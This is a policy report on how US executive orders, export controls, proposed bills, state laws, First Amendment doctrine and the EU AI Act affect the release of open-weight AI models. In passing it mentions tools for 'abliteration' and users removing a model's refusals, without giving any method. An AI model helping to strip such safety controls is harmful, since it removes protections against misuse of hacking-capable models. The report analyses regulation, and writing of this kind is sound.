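Trump signed an executive order on 3 June requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

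Trump's AI framework lets companies volunteer closed models for government review. It expressly doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The tests also don't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate with the American government.

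The framework therefore neither stops nor delays open releases. It may slightly encourage them, since a developer that publishes its weights avoids a review that a closed competitor is under pressure to accept. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that applying voluntary rules only to closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie. He wanted a predictable process set out in law. Mitchell reported that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

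### What export controls can reach

Export controls work on things their owners can still withhold. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawyers disagree about whether using a model on an American server counts as an export.

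Such an order would amount to a ban if the department sent it to an American developer before an open release, because nobody can publish a file to Americans only. It would have almost no effect if it arrived a day after publication. Ordinary American export rules exempt published information, so the department would have to argue that the weights were not yet public, or change the exemption.

Chinese weights don't originate in the United States, so American export law can't stop Chinese developers from publishing them. It can restrict the chips used to train their models, as the November rule on overseas data centres does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was also considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, as part of the annual defence bill.

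If chip controls work, they will delay Chinese developers' capabilities but not stop them from publishing weights, so more of the models they release may not be near the frontier. Tighter controls could also make Chinese start-ups more eager to release weights, because they would depend even more on other companies to serve their models.

### Bills that could block or encourage a release

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers most of the bills below. Information on the Senate draft comes from a Reuters report, relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

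| Proposal | Main power or duty | Likely effect on American open releases |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary may suspend development, deployment or internal use in an emergency | Stop, but rarely |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security may order a shutdown or slowdown | Stop, if it covers copies held by others |
| Senate draft, September | Government may block unsafe models | Stop |
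| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause until a new agency exists | Stop, for the most advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing and verification led by the standards agency NIST | Delay |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Lawsuits over hacking by AI agents | Discourage |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Commerce Department promotes American open models | Encourage |

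The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to an "imminent catastrophic risk", a demanding test. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft the bill is based on defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required them to hire licensed outside auditors. That definition would cover Nvidia and Meta but exclude most open-weight start-ups. An auditor might warn officials about a dangerous model before its release, when the emergency power would be useful.

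Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. Developers cannot do that to weights on other people's computers. Open releases can continue if the requirement covers only what the developer runs, as SB 1047's did, but if it covers every copy, near-frontier open weights would become illegal even if the bill doesn't mention them.

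Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, which could make it harder to distribute tools for abliteration. It is one of the few proposals that address what people do with a model after its weights are released, though small programs that anyone can copy are difficult to suppress.

Lawsuits would deter some open developers much more than others. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, a second-generation release was worth $60 million to the small follower and $1,450 million to the chip seller, after subtracting an expected cost of harm equal to 5 percent of the damages. If a liability law doubled the damages, that expected cost would also double.

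| | Small follower | Chip seller |
|---|---|---|
| Damages before the law | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Damages awarded under the law | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Most it can actually pay | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Value of release before the law | +$60 million | +$1,450 million |
| Value of release under the law | +$60 million | −$1,050 million |

Larger damages awards would lead a rich company to stop publishing its weights, while a smaller follower that couldn't pay such awards would continue. Mandatory insurance would influence the smaller company more, because the company would have to pay for the risk in advance. A Chinese developer with few American assets could ignore both the awards and the insurance requirement.

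The Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152, according to Legis1) is the main attempt to encourage release. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with start-ups on adoption, and publish comparisons of foreign and American models on cost and performance. It would also assess foreign models for risks such as leaking personal data and helping with biological weapons. The bill would create demand for American open models but wouldn't pay anyone to train them, and its risk reports could later give officials grounds for restricting Chinese models.

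The Manhattan Institute proposes a stronger incentive, protection from antitrust law, which leading American companies want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe to publish and no threat to the companies' secrets. The institute admits that the range of models meeting these conditions is narrow. GLM-5.3 probably narrowed it further, since a model that beats it at programming is likely to be good at hacking too. The plan would therefore depend on companies removing some abilities, or on testers accepting a level of risk that Chinese developers have already accepted.

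### After the November elections

A House report published on 21 November shows how much American companies now depend on Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. The House investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5.

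Uren found the report vague about the security risks because it warned that ordinary tests might miss problems but did not show that any existed. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks the files before using them. The report recommended building up American open models, tightening chip controls and acting against distillation. Uren thought building up American models was by far the best of these ideas, because companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative.

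Congress appears to have passed no limit on publishing weights by early December. The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author, to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. A scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset forced Huang, the letter's best-known supporter, out of Nvidia for 11 days in November and strengthened the case for chip controls.

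### State laws and free speech

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and doesn't prohibit any release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a company from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law is closer to California's. Laws like these could delay an open release while the developer writes the paperwork, but developers can do that during training. A company that released a model against its own published rules could also face embarrassment.

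Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the federal package would replace all three states' frontier rules. For three years, a separate part of the draft would override state laws on how companies build models. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could again pass stricter limits on open weights.

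Any American law that required permission to publish would also face a free-speech challenge. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Publishing weights resembles publishing code, and researchers rely on both in the same way. But a person can read code, while weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing until a computer runs them. Another appeals court ruled in 2001 that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. No court seems to have decided whether weights are speech.

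The free-speech objection is strongest against a rule requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing, because courts are especially suspicious of restraints on speech before it happens. A ban on Chinese models could also meet resistance, since Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, although in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that threatened to ban TikTok. Rules on what federal agencies may buy, or on chip exports, hardly raise the issue. Cato goes beyond the case law, arguing that limiting open models would give the government more control over people's access to information, whichever company the rule was meant to restrain.

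### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which include all the large language models discussed here. It exempts open-source models from some duties because anyone can inspect their published weights and documentation. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
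|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

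The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception and the European Commission can designate smaller models. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. The largest Chinese training runs fall well short of California's threshold but, by Epoch AI's estimate, are about twice the European one. The European presumption probably doesn't cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, and even if every chip had performed 10^15 operations a second throughout, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24.

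The exemption ends there because regulators learn little from published weights about whether a model is dangerous, and dangers are harder to fix once the weights are public. For this reason, the Act's preamble calls for developers who plan an open release to notify the Commission early.

A developer can also lose the exemption because of its licence, whatever the model's size. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't count as open source if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement for some uses. The licences for Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 all require large hosting companies to sign such agreements, so their developers would probably have to provide the full documentation.

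The EU's duties for systemic-risk models don't forbid publication. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for meeting those duties, which requires companies to protect weights against theft only until the weights are published or deleted, so its drafters expected some open releases. But a company that follows the code must also judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model. If a model has strong hacking skills and users can remove its refusals, an honest assessment could lead the company to delay the release, filter the training data or withhold the weights.

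The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Such a request could stop a European company like Mistral from releasing a model, or get a released model removed from a download site, but it couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power against an open model.

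A foreign developer can also exclude Europe from its licence. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to the models from companies and individuals based in the EU, while everyone else could download them. A Chinese developer could easily add a similar clause. European businesses that obey licences would then be unable to use the model, but attackers in Europe could still download it from any site that hosted a copy.
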